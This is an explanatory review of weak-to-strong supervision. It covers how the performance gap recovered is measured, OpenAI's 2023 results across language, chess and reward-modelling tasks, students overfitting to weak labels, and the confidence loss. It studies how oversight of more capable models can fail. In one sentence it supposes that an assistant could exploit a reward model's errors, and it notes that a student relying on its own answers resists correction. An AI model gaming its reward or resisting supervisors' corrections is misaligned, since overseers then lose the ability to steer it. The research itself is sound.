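# How weak-to-strong supervision degrades as the capability gap widens

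## What is measured when a weak model supervises a strong one

In weak-to-strong supervision, a less capable model or a person trains or judges a more capable AI model. Interest in it comes from developers' current reliance on human judgment to shape the behaviour of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and training makes the responses they prefer more likely. This works well as long as people can tell a good response from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, they may no longer be able to check whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. Training would still use their ratings, even though some would be wrong and nobody would know which ones.

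Supervision is hard to study directly when people cannot check the work, because they also cannot measure how much performance is lost to poor supervision. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) proposed an experiment in which a small language model stands in for the person and supervises a large one, which stands in for the system the person cannot check. The researchers already have the correct answers to the task, so they can measure the loss exactly.

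### The experiment

The researchers start with a small model and a large one, both pretrained on a great deal of text but not trained for the task. They split the task's training data into two halves. They fine-tune the small model (train it further on this one task) on the first half, using the correct answers, to produce the weak supervisor. The supervisor then labels the second half, and the large model is fine-tuned on these weak labels, mistakes included, to produce the strong student. Finally, the researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct answers to produce the strong ceiling, and they score all three models on the same separate test.

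The set-up has changed little since. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lists the same steps and the same three scores. The set-up is convenient because it works with any pair of models and any task with known answers. But the strong ceiling exists only in this stand-in for human supervision, because there are no correct labels to train it on for work that no person can evaluate.

Training rewards the student for reproducing its supervisor's labels, and a student that did so perfectly would get the supervisor's score. Burns and colleagues hoped for a higher score because a large pretrained model should already have most of what the task requires. If it can write complicated code, it should also have some grasp of whether a piece of code follows an instruction. The weak labels then need only indicate which ability the researchers want. This is elicitation, which means getting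 a model to use an ability it already has rather than teaching it a new one.

Awano and Suzuki (2026) make the idea precise for small neural networks in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their setup, the correct reward for a task depends on a single direction in a space of *d* dimensions. Pre-training has given the strong model a smaller subspace, of *s* dimensions, that contains this direction, but not the direction itself. Training on the weak model's outputs then finds the direction within this subspace, using a number of samples that grows roughly as *s*^(3/2) and does not depend on *d*. The weak model's errors limit how closely the result is guaranteed to align with the true direction.

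Elicitation may not account for all of the gain. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 12 pairs of models and found that students gained more on tasks where their predictions differed more from the supervisor's. They attribute this to complementary knowledge, meaning that the small model gets some things right that the large one does not, and its labels pass these on. This is closer to teaching than to elicitation. When the capability gap is wide, a very weak supervisor's labels might still be enough to elicit an ability the student already has, but the weaker the supervisor, the less knowledge it has to pass on.

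### Performance gap recovered

The usual summary of the experiment is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling score − supervisor score)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the ceiling model 80% and the student 70%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and the student has recovered 10 of them, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. The shortfall, ceiling minus student, is 10 points. The table compares this case with two others, and all the numbers are invented.

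| Supervisor | Ceiling | Student | PGR | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 70 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 60 | 95 | 77.5 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| 78 | 80 | 77 | −0.5 | 3 |

With a ceiling of 95, PGR is the same as with a ceiling of 80, but weak supervision now costs 17.5 points. A little algebra gives the general relation:

shortfall = (1 − PGR) × (ceiling score − supervisor score)

So if PGR holds steady while the gap in accuracy doubles, the shortfall doubles too. PGR can even rise while the shortfall grows. With the supervisor at 60 and the ceiling at 95, a student at 81 has a PGR of 0.6 and a shortfall of 14 points, both higher than in the first row.

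In the case with the supervisor at 78, the student is one point below its supervisor and three below the ceiling, yet PGR is −0.5 because the denominator is only two points. One more point for the student would bring PGR to 0, and three more would bring it to 1. On a test of 1,000 questions, sampling error is about 1.3 points for an accuracy near 80%, so a PGR computed across this narrow gap is mostly noise. When the supervisor beats the ceiling model, PGR is meaningless. For example, a supervisor at 82, a ceiling of 80 and a student at 78 give a PGR of 2, even though the student scores below both.

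Researchers have encountered all of these problems in practice. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, trained on 25 datasets and set aside four on which the supervisor, student and ceiling model all scored almost perfectly. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), which used model pairs as close in size as Llama 2 7B and 13B, treats PGR as invalid when the supervisor outperforms the ceiling model. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in PGR between weak models gave no meaningful insight, and it reports its main results as test accuracy.

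PGR also depends on the performance measure used to compute it. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines PGR through reductions in error, which gives the same value as using accuracy if error is 100 minus accuracy. EleutherAI, however, scores its models by how reliably they rank positive examples above negative ones, and a PGR computed from that score may differ from one computed from the same models' accuracy. OpenAI's headline curves for language tasks show the median PGR over many datasets, and a median of ratios does not correspond to any single shortfall.

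The ceiling is not a strict upper limit either. Goel and colleagues argue that a student which made full use of its supervisor's complementary knowledge could exceed it, so the usual ceiling may be set too low. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that for a simple class of learners, neither beating the supervisor nor reaching the ceiling implies the other. *Discrepancies are Virtue* adds a more practical comparison, the outperforming ratio. It divides the error of a strong model trained directly on the correct labels used to train the supervisor by the error of the strong student. If the ratio is below 1, it would have been better to train the strong model on those labels directly.

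PGR also depends on the amount of training. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited weak labels, a student should in principle learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, which would reduce PGR to 0. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) in which adding more of these outputs eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even across a large gap in capacity. Comparing PGRs from different amounts of training can therefore mislead.

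### Two ways to widen the gap

A researcher can widen the gap by swapping in a weaker supervisor or by swapping in a stronger student. These are different experiments.

When the gap widens because the supervisor is weaker, the supervisor's score drops but the ceiling stays the same, because the large model has not changed. If the supervisor scores 70, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 80, PGR is 0.5. With a supervisor that scores 50, the student might reach only 74. The student's score would then be six points lower and its shortfall from the ceiling would grow from 10 to 16, but PGR would rise to 0.6 because the supervisor's score fell by more, 20 points.

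With a stronger student, the ceiling rises while the supervisor's score stays the same. In a small image experiment by Burns and colleagues, for example, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that labelled 56.6% of the test images correctly. The students were simple classifiers on top of two pretrained vision models, the second considerably stronger than the first.

| Student model | Ceiling | Student | PGR | Shortfall (points) |
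|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 57.8% | 3.0 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 74.9 | 64.2 | 41.5% | 10.7 |

The stronger student classified more images correctly than the weaker student trained on the same poor labels, but it left far more of its ability unused. This is an improvement if the aim is a good classifier, but not if the aim is to make full use of the model.

A weaker supervisor and a stronger student both widen the gap, but they can move PGR in opposite directions on the same kind of task. In OpenAI's language tests, PGR fell when the supervisor was weaker but rose when the student was stronger. On chess puzzles, both changes lowered it. The claim that recovery falls as the gap widens is therefore incomplete unless it includes which model changed.

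### Four scales for the gap

Researchers have measured the width of the gap in compute, in accuracy, in problem difficulty and in rating points.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to pre-train a model, and researchers usually count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. It has no upper limit, and researchers know it before they run any test. Burns and colleagues also use it to describe the gap that supervision may have to bridge, which their alignment plan assumes is perhaps four orders of magnitude. But a gap in compute does not determine the gap in ability on a particular task. EleutherAI's student had 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor, which by the group's rule of thumb means roughly 250 times the compute, yet that gap made no measurable difference to the scores on four of the 25 datasets.

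Measured by accuracy, the gap is the number of percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, which is the denominator of PGR. The range is narrow because guessing scores 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task, and even very different models score about the same near 100%. A more serious problem is that two supervisors with the same accuracy can make quite different mistakes. Burns and colleagues flipped just enough correct labels to match a weak model's error rate, and PGR varied widely depending on how they chose which labels to flip. A student can average out random flips, but it soon learns the pattern if the wrong labels are all on the longest questions. In a theoretical case from Li and Cai, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The same accuracy gap can therefore lead to quite different outcomes.

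A gap in difficulty is a difference between the training problems and the test problems, and it doesn't require a second model. Difficulty is hard to define. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used seven measures, including school grade, expert rating, question length and the number of reasoning steps. Models did worse on harder problems by every measure, but the measures correlated only weakly with each other. For example, a question from a late school grade may need few steps, and a long question may be simple.

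The Elo rating system comes from chess. Players gain points by winning and lose them by losing, and a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. The website lichess.org treats each attempt at a chess puzzle as a game between a person and the puzzle, so puzzles also have ratings, which Burns and colleagues used to separate easy puzzles from hard ones. A rating depends on the pool of opponents, here human players, so a puzzle rated as easy can be hard for a model. The same team also had GPT-4 compare the difficulty of questions in pairs and computed ratings from its choices. These ratings matched human judgements fairly well in mathematics but not on some language tasks, where GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder even though the extra context may have helped small models.

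There is no general way to convert between the four measures of the capability gap. Converting a hundredfold difference in compute into rating points would require measuring the same models both ways on the same task, and the result would hold only for that task and that pool of opponents. If recovery collapses at a gap of 400 rating points in one experiment, we can't infer from that the compute gap at which it might collapse in another.

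### Weak labels, and correct labels on easy problems only

In the experiment described so far, the supervisor labels every problem, easy or hard, and some of the labels are wrong. An alternative, called easy-to-hard generalization, is to train the student only on easy problems, which people can often label reliably, and then test it on hard ones. The labels are all correct, but what the student learns may not carry over to the hard problems. Real human supervision would probably involve both wrong labels and imperfect carryover, since people's labels tend to be right on easy cases and to get worse as the cases get harder.

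Because there is no weak model in the easy-to-hard experiment, PGR has no supervisor score to start from. Hase and colleagues start from the untrained student instead, prompted with the question and given no examples. Their supervision gap recovered is

(score after easy training − untrained score) / (score after hard training − untrained score)

with all three scores taken on hard test problems. The change of baseline is more than bookkeeping. If the untrained student scores 70 on the hard problems, easy training brings it to 78 and hard training to 80, the supervision gap recovered is 0.8. Against a weak supervisor who scored 60 on the same test, PGR would be 0.9. The two figures should not share an axis.

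PGR can also be positive when training on weak labels has made the student worse, because it doesn't take into account the student's score before training. Hase and colleagues observed that an untrained large model can greatly outperform a trained small one. Suppose that the untrained student scores 70, its supervisor 60 and the ceiling model 80, and that training on weak labels lowers the student's score to 68. PGR is then 0.4. Burns and colleagues saw something like this on chess puzzles, where strong students with very weak supervisors sometimes scored below the same model without training.

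### Three candidate answers on a plot

A plot can show how the shortfall changes as the capability gap grows. The gap goes on the horizontal axis, measured on a single scale and widened by changing only one of the two models, and the shortfall goes on the vertical axis. Plotting PGR alongside the shortfall helps, for the reasons above.

If weak supervision degrades smoothly, the shortfall grows steadily, and researchers can predict it at wide gaps by extrapolating from narrow ones. Suppose the shortfall is 4 points at a gap of two orders of magnitude of compute and 8 points at four. It should then be near 12 points at six, and researchers could check that prediction before relying on it. The trend need not be linear, but any curvature has to be visible at the narrow gaps for the extrapolation to work. PGR may fall gently, stay flat, or even rise in this case.

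Sudden failure would look much the same at first. The shortfall stays small over a range of gaps, then a small further increase drops the student to its supervisor's level or below, and PGR falls to about 0. Measurements taken before the drop would give little or no warning. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly abrupt change as the student's pre-training progresses, rather than as the gap widens. However, results can appear to show a sudden drop where there is none. Three or four model sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden drop from a steep decline, and when the gap is narrow, PGR can vary widely because its denominator is tiny.

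The remaining possibility is that there is no trend researchers can extrapolate. Each task might still give a clean line, but loss might grow with the gap on one task and shrink on another, and the slope might change when researchers train for longer or weaken the supervisor instead of strengthening the student. A curve fitted to one set of results would then fail to predict the next. It would be even less useful for students more capable than any human, because nobody could measure the ceiling to check the prediction.

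## 2023: OpenAI's first results across seven orders of magnitude of compute

Burns and colleagues reported the first measurements for such a plot in December 2023. They trained pairs of OpenAI models on three kinds of task, and in almost every pairing the student beat its supervisor. The task strongly affected how much of the gap the student recovered and whether recovery rose or fell as the gap widened.

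### Models and tasks

All the models were base models, which OpenAI had pretrained to predict text but not yet trained to act as assistants. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. GPT-4 was the largest, and the smallest used roughly a ten-millionth of its compute. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a model in this series with about the same ability as GPT-2. The series does not include the released GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

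Because the models all come from one family, compute is a better guide to their capability than it would be across different developers' models. The supervisor and student also learned from the same text, which may limit how much the supervisor knows that the student does not.

For the language tasks, the team converted 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense, reading comprehension and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. They split each multiple-choice question into several question-answer pairs, and the model judged whether each answer was right. Each test set had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so random guessing would score 50%.

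In the chess task, the model reads the moves of a game up to the puzzle position and writes the best next move. A position usually allows dozens of legal moves, so guessing scores close to zero. The test had 5,000 puzzles, enough to keep the sampling error on any score below one percentage point.

The third task was reward modelling, a step in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and its scores guide the assistant's training. Burns and colleagues used comparisons that OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT. The "correct" label was the response that a human labeller chose.

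The training procedure also varied between the tasks:

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak label | a probability | the single most likely move | a probability |
| Passes through the training data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Early stopping | yes, using weak labels | no | no |

Early stopping means ending training, or going back to an earlier version of the model, once the score on held-out examples stops improving. On the language tasks, that score measured agreement with the weak labels rather than the correct labels.

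The team looked at correct test answers many times while developing its methods. As a safeguard, it kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that work until the end.

In a February 2024 talk, Burns and colleagues said they had also simplified the experiments by mostly choosing tasks that a model can do in a single pass and by not letting the models reason in writing before answering. The findings therefore apply to 2023 base models that answer immediately, and may not carry over to student models that work through a problem first.

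### Language tasks

Burns and colleagues plot accuracy against the student's compute, with one curve for each supervisor and one for the ceiling. A supervisor's curve would be flat if students only imitated it, and would lie on the ceiling curve if they recovered their full performance. The median curves for the language tasks slope upwards but stay well below the ceiling.

PGR was above 20% even when students had many orders of magnitude more compute than their very weak supervisors. It rose with the size of both the student and the supervisor, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

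The figures for the widest gaps are less clear. In their introduction, Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it. Later they give a median PGR of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The two figures may refer to different supervisors. In one example from the talk, the GPT-2-level model has an accuracy of about 62% and GPT-4 about 90%. Recovering half of that gap would bring the student to 76%, while recovering a quarter would bring it to only 69%, 21 points below GPT-4's 90%. The 25% figure is safer to use for the widest gap because it explicitly describes the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

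When the gap widens because the student is stronger, PGR rises, but the shortfall almost certainly grows too. With the smallest supervisor, even GPT-4 failed to recover about 75% of the accuracy gap. Unless a smaller student did worse than that same supervisor, its shortfall was at most 100% of its own, narrower gap. GPT-4's shortfall must therefore be larger if its gap is more than a third wider than the smaller student's. Medians over 22 datasets need not follow this arithmetic exactly, but the condition is easy to meet. A student only slightly larger than its supervisor might have a ceiling a few points above it, compared with 28 points in the example.

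Weakening the supervisor, by contrast, lowers PGR. With GPT-4 as the student, PGR is often above half under the better supervisors but only about a quarter under the smallest. The student's shortfall from its ceiling then grows both because the accuracy gap is wider and because the student recovers a smaller share of it. For example, suppose the ceiling stays at 90% and a supervisor at 80% accuracy is replaced with one at 62%. If PGR falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the shortfall grows from 5 points to 21.

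Burns and colleagues write that recovery on the language tasks rose or stayed about the same as the gap widened. Given their other results, this can only be true when the gap widens because the student gets stronger.

The 20% mark is probably just where the measurements end, not a floor. Recovery has to reach zero at some point, because labels from a supervisor that guesses at random contain no information about the task. A supervisor at 62% accuracy is only 12 points above guessing. Near the bottom of the range, another tenfold change in compute may make little difference to label quality, which would make PGR look steadier when plotted against compute than against accuracy.

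### Chess puzzles

On chess, performance gap recovered (PGR) was lower with smaller supervisors and, for any given supervisor, fell as the student grew. It was above 40% for some small gaps between supervisor and student, and close to zero with the smallest supervisors.

With the smallest supervisors, the accuracy curves look flat. Much larger students chose moves about as badly as much smaller ones, although they would have scored far higher if trained on correct moves. When a curve is flat, the gap between a student's accuracy and that ceiling grows by as much as the ceiling rises. Some of the other curves rise and then level off, and Burns and colleagues suspect that they may even turn downwards, a pattern called inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

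This is the clearest decline of the three. Burns and colleagues describe recovery falling until hardly any is left, with no sharp break. An engineer who measured PGR at several small gaps would have seen it falling. On the language tasks, the same engineer would have drawn the wrong lesson, because PGR rose as the student got stronger.

It is hard to say why chess behaves so differently, because the two experiments differ in several ways. A yes-or-no label includes a probability, so a value of 0.55 shows that the supervisor was unsure, while a chess label is only a single move. Chess students also made five passes through their data with no early stopping, which gave them more opportunity to learn the supervisor's mistakes. And a chess position allows many wrong answers, rather than the one allowed by a yes-or-no question. Any of these could account for part of the difference in results,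 so the results do not show that weak supervision degrades faster on chess because of the task itself.

### Reward modelling

Reward modelling gave the worst results, with students usually recovering roughly 10% of the gap. Even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute, PGR almost never exceeded 20%.

Recovery here is already poor at narrow gaps, so it has little room to decline. As the student grows, PGR stays about the same or rises slightly. In the talk, Burns and colleagues described the accuracy curves as quite flat, though the students still did better than their supervisors. At a PGR of 10%, the student fails to recover 90% of the accuracy gap.

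In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Burns and colleagues plot the reward-modelling scores on an axis from 60 to 72%. The gap between the weakest supervisor and the best ceiling is therefore at most about 12 points, and a PGR of 10% across that gap is little more than one point. Across a gap of three points, the difference between a PGR of 10% and one of 20% is 0.3 points. Reducing the sampling error on a single score to that size would take about 25,000 test comparisons. The low level of recovery is well established because it holds across many pairs of models, but any trend within that low range is much less certain.

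Burns and colleagues could not explain the poor results, but they tested one possibility, that the idea of a preferred response is not prominent enough in what the model has learned. Before the student saw any weak labels, they gave it extra training on the conversations and responses with the human preferences removed. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. This fits the explanation, but the student still recovered less than half of the gap.

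### What the median over 22 datasets leaves out

The rise on the language tasks is a rise in a median, and a median can hide a collapse. Take three invented datasets, with PGR measured for a small, a medium and a large student:

| Dataset | Small student | Medium student | Large student |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| B | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Median | 25% | 25% | 25% |

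The median is flat, although weak supervision works increasingly well on A and fails completely on C. With 22 datasets, different datasets can also determine the median as the models grow, so a smooth median curve may not resemble the curve for any single task. A median PGR of 25% at the widest gap means that about half of the datasets were at or below that level.

Burns and colleagues plot all 22 datasets separately in an appendix, and some don't follow the median pattern. On some, accuracy eventually falls as the model grows, even when the training labels are correct. PGR is hard to interpret on these datasets because the ceiling drops as the student gets larger. The accuracy gap can then shrink as the compute gap widens, and PGR may swing widely even if weak supervision hasn't become better or worse.

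For confidentiality, the appendix labels each panel with a number from a random ordering instead of the dataset's name. Outside readers can see that the curves differ, but can't tell which datasets do well. Four of the 22 datasets come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments about justice, duty, virtue and well-being. These are closer to what developers want human supervision to convey than a test of grammar is, but readers can't check whether recovery is worse on them than on science questions, or whether it depends on how hard the task is. The variation between datasets is therefore of little use for predicting results on a new task.

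### Five weak labels in a prompt

Besides fine-tuning, weak labels can be used in few-shot prompting, where the model reads a few solved examples and then a new question, without any change to its parameters. Burns and colleagues tried this on seven of the language datasets, with five examples in each prompt.

OpenAI first tested prompting with correct labels. Most models did poorly, both with five examples and with none (zero-shot prompting). The largest models did far better, and on many of the tasks five examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on the full training set. Much of the ability the tasks require is evidently easy to elicit from these models.

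Next, the weak supervisor labelled the five examples. The student's accuracy was lower than with correct labels, but it improved with stronger supervisors, as it had under fine-tuning. Weak labels therefore reduce accuracy even without training in which the student could learn to copy them. The quality of five labels also depends largely on chance. If a supervisor is right 62% of the time and its errors are independent, all five labels will be correct in only about 9% of prompts.

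More surprisingly, small students did much worse when prompted with five weakly labelled examples than when fine-tuned on a whole training set of weak labels, but the largest students did at least as well with prompting. This makes sense if the labels mainly serve to identify the task, because a very capable model needs few examples to recognise a familiar task. Further weak labels would then add little except more of the supervisor's mistakes.

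Some of the rise in PGR on the language tasks may also reflect how little supervision a large model needs on well-known kinds of question. At a talk shortly before the paper came out, an audience member asked whether the strong model might do better if it ignored the weak labels. Burns and colleagues had found that zero-shot prompting was competitive only for the very largest models, but those are the students at the widest gaps, where one would most like to credit the weak supervisor for the result. Tasks like those in the seven datasets may also have appeared in some form in the models' pre-training data, which would help prompting in particular.

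A further experiment suggests that a student trained on weak labels falls short partly because it does not use all the ability it has. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses only a model's internal activations, on correct labels. Averaged over a subset of the language tasks, a probe on the original model reached 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. Training on weak labels had made the correct distinction easier to read from the model's activations, even though the model's own answers remained well short of 82%. This does not solve the problem, since the probe needs correct labels.

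### Does human supervision scale poorly?

Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback, as it is used today, would have trouble with models more capable than people, but their confidence varied. In the list of findings in their December 2023 paper, they wrote that it "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". In the announcement that day, they wrote only that it "could scale poorly", and in the 2024 conference version of the paper they changed "will likely" to "may".

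The three trends give uneven support to this conclusion:

| Task | Weaker supervisor, same student | Stronger student, same supervisor | PGR at the widest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (median) | PGR falls | PGR rises | about 25% |
| Chess | PGR falls | PGR falls | close to 0 |
| Reward modelling | PGR stays low | PGR stays low, flat or slightly rising | roughly 10% |

In the coming years, the models that humans supervise will become stronger, while the humans will not become much weaker. The relevant column is therefore the one in which only the student changes. If "scale poorly" means that stronger students recover a smaller share of the gap, the chess results in that column support the claim, the language results count against it, and the reward modelling results do neither.

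The claim that weak-to-strong supervision degrades is better supported if it means that the student falls further short of its ceiling as the gap widens. This shortfall grows on chess, where PGR falls while the ceiling rises. It very probably grows on the language tasks too, even though PGR rises. On reward modelling, it grows with the ceiling as long as PGR stays near 10%. A developer who cares about the size of the shortfall has reason to worry about all three.

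The clearest support comes from how much performance was lost at wide capability gaps, regardless of the trend. With the weakest supervisors, GPT-4 failed to recover about three quarters of the performance gap on the median language dataset and nearly all of it on chess. On reward modelling, the task most like developers' actual use of human feedback, students failed to recover most of the performance gap at every capability gap tested. These results are good evidence that training on weak labels alone would have been inadequate for models of that generation. They are weaker evidence about the trend, because we can learn little about wider gaps from a method that already does badly at narrow ones.

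Burns and colleagues also did not test the step from reward models to reinforcement learning. They measured how often a reward model agrees with human choices, but did not use it to train an assistant. A reward model that is a few points less accurate might make almost no difference to the assistant, or the assistant might learn to exploit the cases the reward model gets wrong. Measuring agreement on a fixed set of comparisons cannot show which would happen.

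## 2023: Overfitting at wide gaps and two methods that reduce the loss

The results for all three tasks compare students after training has ended. Burns and colleagues also scored students during training, and at wide gaps the students often scored higher partway through than at the end.

### Accuracy over the course of training

On reward modelling, students close to their supervisors in capability usually kept improving until training ended. At wider gaps, students' accuracy measured against the correct labels often rose at first, then started to fall well before they had gone through their training data once.

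These students were learning their supervisor's pattern of labelling, including its mistakes, before they had seen any example twice. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples, typically after seeing them several times. Because the supervisor's pattern carries over to new examples, a student's agreement with the weak labels can keep rising on held-out data while its accuracy on the correct labels drops.

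To measure the effect of overfitting, Burns and colleagues compared each final student with its best checkpoint during training. Stopping at that checkpoint would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Both figures are probably slightly too high, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck.

Finding the best point requires correct labels, so developers can't use this stopping rule for work that nobody can check. They would have only the weak labels, and the model's agreement with those may still be rising after its accuracy has peaked. On the language tasks, early stopping based on weak labels gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping at the best point and captured only about a third of the possible gain.

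Training for too long also explains only part of the loss. On reward modelling, stopping at the ideal point would raise PGR by 5 points, from roughly 10% to 15%. Combining ideal stopping with the extra training on unlabelled conversations described earlier still raised PGR to only about 30 to 40%.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show how stopping early can help in a simple network in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons, the student has an unlimited number, and the student learns the supervisor's outputs starting from zero. It learns different components of those outputs at different rates. After training time *t*, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψ*t*) of a component with rate ψ. At time 5, that is 99% of a component with rate 1, but only 5% of a component with rate 0.01. If the task lies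 mostly in fast components and many of the supervisor's mistakes lie in slow ones, a student that stops at time 5 has learned most of the task and few of those mistakes. By time 500 it has learned at least 99% of both, and with unlimited time its error equals the supervisor's.

In this model, stopping training at the right time can at best square the supervisor's error, so an error of 0.1 could become 0.01 on a scale where an untrained student has an error of 1. But a task with parts that the student learns quickly and parts it learns slowly may need two incompatible stopping times. A developer who uses correct labels for a few easy problems to decide when to stop may therefore stop too early for the hard ones. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends avoiding excessive training on weak labels, based on error bounds and experiments with language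 models.

### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was high on all three tasks and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means students were copying mistakes. Suppose a supervisor answers 62% of yes-or-no questions correctly. A perfect student would agree with it on only those 62%. If a student agrees with it on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 18% of the questions.

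Burns and colleagues found that, for a given supervisor, larger students agreed with the supervisor less, even though they have more capacity to fit its labels. On the language tasks, this trend was especially strong on questions the supervisor got wrong.

This is compatible with overfitting at wide gaps, because overfitting is a change in one student during training, while the trend in agreement is a difference between students of different sizes. Suppose the supervisor gets 38 of 100 questions wrong, and every student gets the other 62 right. A small student ends training having copied 30 of the 38 mistakes, so it scores 70. A large student has copied 12 at its best point and 20 by the end, so its score falls from 88 to 80. The large student has overfitted, but it still copies fewer mistakes than the small one. A gap can also be wide because the supervisor is weak, in which case there are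 more mistakes to copy.

Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models struggle to fit other models' errors, at least with limited data. If so, the students' success depends partly on their supervisors' mistakes being hard to predict. They tested this by making the weak labels trivial to imitate. They added "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every question, or the same text with "incorrect", depending on the weak label. Average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002. This result is worrying for human supervision because a model pretrained on human writing may be very good at predicting people's mistakes.

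Larger students can also copy small models well when the supervision is more than a yes or a no. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, used a 0.5-billion-parameter model that scored 39.8% on mathematics problems to supervise models of up to 14 billion parameters from the same family, Qwen2.5. A single pass of fine-tuning on the supervisor's written solutions lowered every student's score to about the supervisor's, and the largest student lost 32 points. The harm from this imitation clearly grew with the gap. Even after a second round of training, in which the supervisor rated the students' own solutions, they scored lower than students that had only the second round, by 6.6 points at 3 billion parameters, 15.7 at 7 billion and 19.4 at 14 billion.

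### The confidence loss

If students lose accuracy by copying mistakes, it may help to reward them for standing by their own answers. Burns and colleagues did this by adding a second term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own hardened prediction)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for assigning a low probability to the target answer. Hardening means rounding the student's probability to 0 or 1. α sets how much weight the student's own answer gets, and when α is 0, the method is plain fine-tuning.

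Suppose the question is whether an answer is right. The supervisor gives a probability of 0.3, so its verdict is "no", and the student gives 0.8. If the cut-off for hardening is 0.5, the student's prediction becomes 1. The formula is equivalent to training on a blend of the two targets:

(1 − α) × 0.3 + α × 1

In plain fine-tuning, the target is 0.3, and training pushes the student towards the supervisor's "no". With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less confident but keeps its answer. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.825, slightly above the student's current 0.8, so training makes the student a little more confident in its answer.

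The team started α at 0 and raised it over the first fifth of training, so that the student could learn the task from the weak labels before its own predictions counted for much. They also reset the cut-off for each batch so that exactly half of the predictions became 1. Otherwise a student could satisfy the added term by confidently answering "yes" to everything. Setting the cut-off this way relies on knowing how common each answer is, and the team considered it practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, so it can't be applied directly to chess moves or written solutions.

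With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For a supervisor at 62% and a ceiling at 90%, this would leave the student about 6 points below the ceiling instead of 21. The student copied the supervisor less, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student agreed with the correct labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. The student also overfitted less. At wide gaps, stopping training at the ideal point would have added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 under plain fine-tuning.

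For smaller students, the loss gave slightly worse results than plain fine-tuning. It helps the student keep its own answer whether or not that answer is correct, so it improves results only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. That is likely when a very capable model has a very weak supervisor, and much less likely when they are close in ability. The loss also helped little, or did some harm, on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a theory relating the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its supervisor, but disagreement alone doesn't show that the student has improved.

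The improvement at wide gaps is too large to dismiss, but how steeply it grows with the gap is less certain. The team set the maximum α to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others, so part of the difference between sizes may come from that setting. They kept GPT-4 out of the tuning, which makes it less likely that they fitted the result to that model. Several standard ways of limiting overfitting, including stronger weight decay, dropout and updating only a small part of each layer, brought no significant improvement. The confidence loss therefore seems to help by drawing on the student's existing knowledge as well as by limiting overfitting.

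Relying on the student's own answers can make it harder for the supervisor to change the student's behaviour. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) describes an experiment in which a weak model taught a response style to GPT-4o mini, a small commercial OpenAI model. OpenAI did not let outsiders change the training loss, so the researchers approximated the confidence loss by training on two answers to each question, one from the weak model and one from the strong model itself. Accuracy improved, but the strong model picked up less of the style. A developer who wants to correct a model's habits could face the same trade-off. EleutherAI later tested the confidence loss itself on open models.

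### Bootstrapping on chess

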